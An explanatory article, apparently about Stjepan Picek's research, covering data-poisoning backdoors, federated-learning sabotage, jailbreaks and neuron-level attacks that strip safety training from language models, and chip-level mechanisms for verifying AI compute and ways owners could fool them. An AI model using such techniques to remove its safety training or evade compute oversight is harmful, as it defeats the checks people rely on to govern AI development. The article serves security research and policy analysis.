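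The team placed a trigger a tenth the size of the image in the top-left corner and poisoned 10 percent of the training data with it. The attack succeeded around 100 percent of the time when the trigger appeared. Three other versions, including one with a moving trigger, did about as well. This is a strong result, but it assumes the attacker has a lot of access. Someone who can alter a tenth of the training data is probably a data supplier or the contractor doing the training.

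*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) compares 12 backdoor attacks with 17 defences. Attacks that hide well in the images, or in the network's internal representation of them, still leave conspicuous neurons, which defences that examine the weights can find and weaken. The paper also introduces an attack called Grond that limits these traces too, so defenders' advantage may not last. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Picek and four colleagues presented BAN, a method that looks for backdoors by adding noise to a network's neurons.

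### When most participants are malicious

Federated learning gives attackers another way to sabotage a model. Suppose ten hospitals train a shared model. Each trains it on its own patients' data and sends only the changes to a server, which averages them. A hospital that an attacker controls can send poisoned changes. Many defences discard changes that differ from most of the others, but if six of the ten hospitals are malicious, these defences discard the changes from the four honest ones.

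*MUDGUARD* (2022), by Rui Wang, Picek and five colleagues, is designed for this case. The server groups similar changes, averages each group separately and sends each result only to the hospitals in that group, a method the team calls Model Segmentation. Ideally, the six attackers get a corrupted model and the four honest hospitals get a clean one, without the server having to identify the honest group. Cryptographic tools keep each hospital's changes private during the grouping, and differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen noise, limits what the changes reveal about patients.

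The design depends on malicious changes looking different from honest ones. An attacker who closely imitates the honest hospitals might be grouped with them, although such similar changes would probably do less damage. An honest hospital with unusual patients could also end up in the wrong group. Privacy tools can create vulnerabilities too. In 2023, Marco Arazzi, Picek and two colleagues presented an attack on federated learning that exploits privacy protections.

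### Language models

Picek's recent work extends to large language models. In 2024 he and four colleagues published a comparison of jailbreaks with the defences against them. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *NeuroStrike*, a 2025 paper by Lichao Wu, Picek, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and three others, examines attacks on the individual neurons of safety-trained models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on defences, cites *NeuroStrike*.

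A model's safety training may depend on a small share of its neurons, so someone with access to the weights could undo it while leaving the model otherwise useful. In *SEAL* (2026), Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, a separate group in Amsterdam, describe the same weakness in models that use only some of their components for each word. Their defence strengthens the components that always run. It cut the success rate of attacks by up to 60 percent and lowered the models' average performance on five general tests by at most 1.4 percent.

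## Verifying AI development through the chips it runs on

Side-channel research studies how chips leak information their owners want to keep secret. Picek has also worked on nearly the opposite problem, which is how to build chips that give outsiders trustworthy information about what the chips' owners are doing. He is one of ten co-authors of *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, May 2025), a report that examines functions built into AI hardware or its firmware to report on, or limit, how people use the hardware.

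The report grew out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised in August 2024 for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. At least three of its ten authors have published ways of reading neural networks off chips, namely Picek, Bhasin and Aydin Aysu, one of the researchers behind TPUXtract. The report marks Aidan O'Gara, Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins as equal contributors and lists Picek ninth. It doesn't show which passages are his, so its policy arguments can only be attributed to the group. The group also had a ten-minute talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, but the programme lists all ten names and doesn't identify the speaker.

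### Why hardware

Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and send abroad, a chip is a physical object, and whoever has it can keep others from using it. O'Gara and colleagues add that only a few companies control the supply: Nvidia dominates AI chip design, TSMC manufactures the chips, and ASML and a few others make the equipment that chip factories need. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end AI chips for data centres, so rules could cover them without affecting phones and laptops. The few companies that train the most advanced models typically use huge numbers of these chips, sometimes more than 100,000.

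Computing power is one of the most promising things to check, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspecting the model itself would be more direct, but according to the same paper, current methods for understanding the inner workings of advanced models can't reliably prove anything about them to another party.

Some governments already base rules on computing power. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Self-reporting may be tolerable when a regulator can fine a company for lying, but much less so between rival states. If each side suspects the other of secretly breaking an agreement, both have a reason to break it first. O'Gara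 and colleagues argue that evidence neither side can fake would relieve much of that pressure. They also hope that governments able to see where chips go will feel less need to extend export restrictions to more countries, though they concede that rolling back existing controls might require extremely high confidence.

### Counting operations and chips

The first of the four mechanisms is verifiable training and inference (inference means running a finished model). Each chip counts its operations with a meter and signs the count with its private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the count came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

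Suppose a law requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations, a threshold that the US set in 2023 and dropped in January 2025. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. A developer who submitted genuine signed counts from only a quarter of the chips would appear to have done 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

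The second mechanism, verifiable cluster configuration, deals with those missing chips. Training a large model requires fast links between thousands of chips, so the hardware could record which chips exchange data, and an auditor could compare that record with the signed counts. The same technology could limit a cluster's size. In one version, the manufacturer assembles a fixed group of chips with fast links to each other and only slow links to the outside. In the other, each chip checks the identities of the chips it communicates with and limits their number to a maximum that a regulator can change.

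Both versions have practical problems. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that a fixed group needs a secure way to accept replacements. If the limit is adjustable, there must be a secure way to change it remotely. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips so that a chip without the right key can't join. Nvidia's H100 already encrypts its connection to the main processor, but they expect the faster links between GPUs to need similar hardware.

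Meters can also help distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, because training keeps many chips busy at a steady rate and produces characteristic traffic between them. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against developers trying to disguise their training runs.

It is harder to check what went into a model or what it can do. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using trusted execution environments, protected parts of a processor whose code and data the rest of the system can't read or change. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the results come out. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer can't train the model to pass the tests because it never sees them. Cloud companies already use this technology to process customers' data without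 seeing it, but its designers weren't trying to protect against an owner with unsupervised physical access to the chip.

### Checking where a chip is

For location verification, a server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge over the internet. The chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives over fibre within 10 ms, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so

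maximum distance = 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is usually closer than the response time suggests, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. If a company in Kuala Lumpur buys the chip and the server is in Singapore, about 300 km away, an answer within 10 ms is quite possible. If someone has smuggled the chip to Shanghai, some 3,800 km from Singapore, the answer can't arrive over fibre in less than 38 ms. Using several servers narrows the area down, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

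The owner can delay the answer, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. A regulator could then assume the chip is in a banned country whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. A smuggler gains more by making the answer arrive faster. Radio signals travel about one and a half times as fast as signals in fibre, so a regulator who can't rule out a radio or satellite link has to allow for a distance of 1,500 km in the example.

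Many location methods estimate distance from the usual speed of internet traffic rather than from this physical limit, which makes their estimates tighter but easier to fool. If ordinary traffic takes 10 ms to reach a place 600 km away and return, a chip 1,000 km away on a very direct private line can look as if it is only 600 km away. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many servers and repeated measurements, which make it harder to fake one location consistently. They think satellite signals might give the extra accuracy needed near the border of a restricted country.

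This method locates whatever device holds the private key. If an owner managed to copy the key to another device, that device could answer from Kuala Lumpur while the original chip was in Shanghai.

### Licences that run out

Offline licensing goes further than reporting, because the chip stops or slows down without permission. A licence here is a small signed file, separate from the export paperwork. For example, licence number 8 might allow one particular chip to perform 10^21 operations, about a month's work at the rate above. The chip checks the regulator's signature to rule out a forgery. It also checks that the licence contains the chip's identity number, so one licence can't unlock a thousand chips, and that the licence is newer than the last one it accepted. A meter then deducts the chip's operations from the allowance.

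The chip can do this without an internet connection, which suits data centres that keep their machines offline for security. The approach has commercial precedents. Personal computers check the signature on their firmware before they start, and Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. An owner might still stockpile licences and use them all at once, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding a secure clock and expiry dates. They would reserve licensing for serious risks or for buyers the seller doesn't trust.

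### When the owner is the attacker

Chip security usually protects the owner from thieves and hackers. When chips are used to verify AI development, the owner may be the attacker, with a reason to make the chip undercount its work or misreport its location. The owner also has the chip in their own data centre for years, so Nvidia's advice after *BarraCUDA*, to prevent physical access, doesn't help.

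A thief who wants to copy a large neural network from a GPU has to recover millions of weights or more. A chip's private key is one short secret, which is what side-channel analysis is best at recovering, so the difficulty of copying a network is little reassurance that the key is safe. Anyone who recovers the key can sign false reports. O'Gara and colleagues want the components that hold keys to resist side-channel analysis, and they cite *CSI NN* as evidence that these techniques keep improving, although that attack was on unprotected chips.

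They distinguish several kinds of protection, which are easiest to picture with a chip in a sealed case:

- A tamper-resistant case costs more to break into than some attackers can afford, but not all.
- A tamper-proof case is beyond the skills and budget of every relevant attacker.
- A tamper-evident case may be easy to open, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that someone has opened it.
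- A tamper-respondent case reacts when someone interferes with it, for example by erasing the chip's keys.

One case can combine several of these. Some designs derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations in the case. Damaging the case changes these variations, so the chip can no longer reconstruct the key, even if the attack happened with the power off. Other designs need a battery to monitor the case while the chip is in storage or in transit.

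Much of the existing research deals with smart cards and other low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so a sealed case has to let out a lot of heat without leaving openings an attacker could use. The case also makes repairs harder. O'Gara and colleagues call for much more testing on AI hardware, and their report does not show that such a case would withstand an attack by a state.

### Surveillance, cost and false alarms

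The Clipper chip is a good precedent for opponents of monitoring hardware. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s for telephone equipment, with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls once they had established their authority to do so. Critics objected to the threat to privacy and the weaknesses in the technology, and the chip was never widely used.

To address this concern, O'Gara and colleagues propose monitoring only large systems of powerful AI chips, disclosing as little as possible, and telling owners about each disclosure and getting their consent. They also suggest publishing the design of the mechanism, but not of the whole chip, so that outsiders can look for hidden functions. A location check with these measures would be very different from the Clipper chip, since the server would receive only a chip's approximate location and no information about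 what it is computing. The CAIS Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, likewise argues that such checks don't enable government surveillance. This argument is weaker for mechanisms that examine training data or test models, because they depend much more on the secrecy of the protected hardware.

Foreign buyers may not believe any of these assurances. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged location tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. The accusation shows how easily a verification feature can look like a foreign government's backdoor, though it doesn't prove that the functions existed.

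A regulator that could switch off chips would have a lot of power over companies and the public, and hackers would have a strong reason to break into its systems. O'Gara and colleagues propose legal limits, judicial review and chips that reject any change to their rules unless several countries have approved it. They add that authoritarian governments already have facial recognition and internet censorship, so the extra harm is unclear. This argument is weak because neither tool lets a government turn off a company's computers. Requiring approval from several countries is a better answer, though it would be hard to negotiate.

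The circuitry may be fairly cheap. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie, one of the report's co-authors, that scatters 10,000 licence-checking blocks across a chip. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use the equivalent of 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Enclosures, testing and lost performance would add to the cost, and O'Gara and colleagues do not estimate the total.

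Delay could be a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that the mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Meanwhile, companies keep buying chips that lack the mechanisms, so O'Gara and colleagues favour methods that work on existing hardware.

False alarms could also interrupt training runs if chips respond to suspected tampering by destroying their keys. If each chip wrongly detected tampering once in a million days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would still have a false alarm every ten days on average. O'Gara and colleagues accept that the mechanisms would have to be highly reliable before anyone adopted them.

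Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites with slower connections. O'Gara and colleagues concede that this would undermine limits on cluster size and make it hard to tell how large a training run is. They expect location checks and licences to be less affected, because those apply to each chip wherever it is.

### Evidence of tampering and checks outside the chip

O'Gara and colleagues would ideally prevent tampering altogether, but Ansari argues that this is the wrong standard. He says tamper-evident hardware is enough if cheating is likely to be detected, and compares verification with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material.

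Whether Ansari is right depends on how much the chip's owner fears getting caught. The 2025 report borrows a distinction between attackers who will spend heavily but want to stay hidden and attackers who don't care who finds out. A state that wants to keep a treaty alive is probably in the first group, and a broken seal would be a serious matter for it. A smuggler with a chip in a secret data centre may well be in the second. No inspector will see that chip's seal, so only a mechanism that disables the chip would help. Ansari's standard is therefore reasonable for treaties with inspections but does little for export controls.

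Ansari also rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, cloud companies' billing records are usable now, while secure counting on the chip still needs research. The H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, designed to help programmers find faults, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. He suggests adapting them for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing a separate processor in a protected enclosure for more demanding cases.

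Other proposals move more of the verification work off the AI chip. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin School, outlines a scheme with dedicated verification hardware in data centres and another data centre that both sides have checked and can use for private computations. With serious effort, it could be ready within a few years. Verification would depend less on the AI chip itself, but the new equipment would need its own protection, and each side would have to allow the other's equipment into its facilities.

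*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how countries could check an agreement to halt or limit AI development. They would need to verify where chips are, that known chips aren't doing large-scale training, and that tests of models are genuine. Inspectors can do much of the work of verifying location with a list of serial numbers and some cameras, but they can't find undeclared data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), co-written by a lead author of the 2025 report, Kulp, combines several approaches and sets out six layers of verification for large-scale AI.

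In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) from Senator Warner's office.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, is the main US proposal for checking where AI chips are. That month, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, argued in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) for chips that can prove their location and need time-limited licences. He combined two of the mechanisms in O'Gara and colleagues' report.

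The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July, its supporters expected it to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the final text, which was due in December, so the checks were not yet law.

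In March, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster has since claimed that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

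Other evidence suggests that rough location checks are feasible. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the bill, mentions demonstrations of delay-based checks on H100s. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia announced a tool in December 2025, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. None of this shows that the checks would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

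The Chip Security Act might not require location signals from chips. In her blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who stresses that she has no legal experience, quotes the version that passed the House committee. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require some security mechanism on exported chips, and periodic visits to the buyer's site would count as one. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so a buyer who knows the date could move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.
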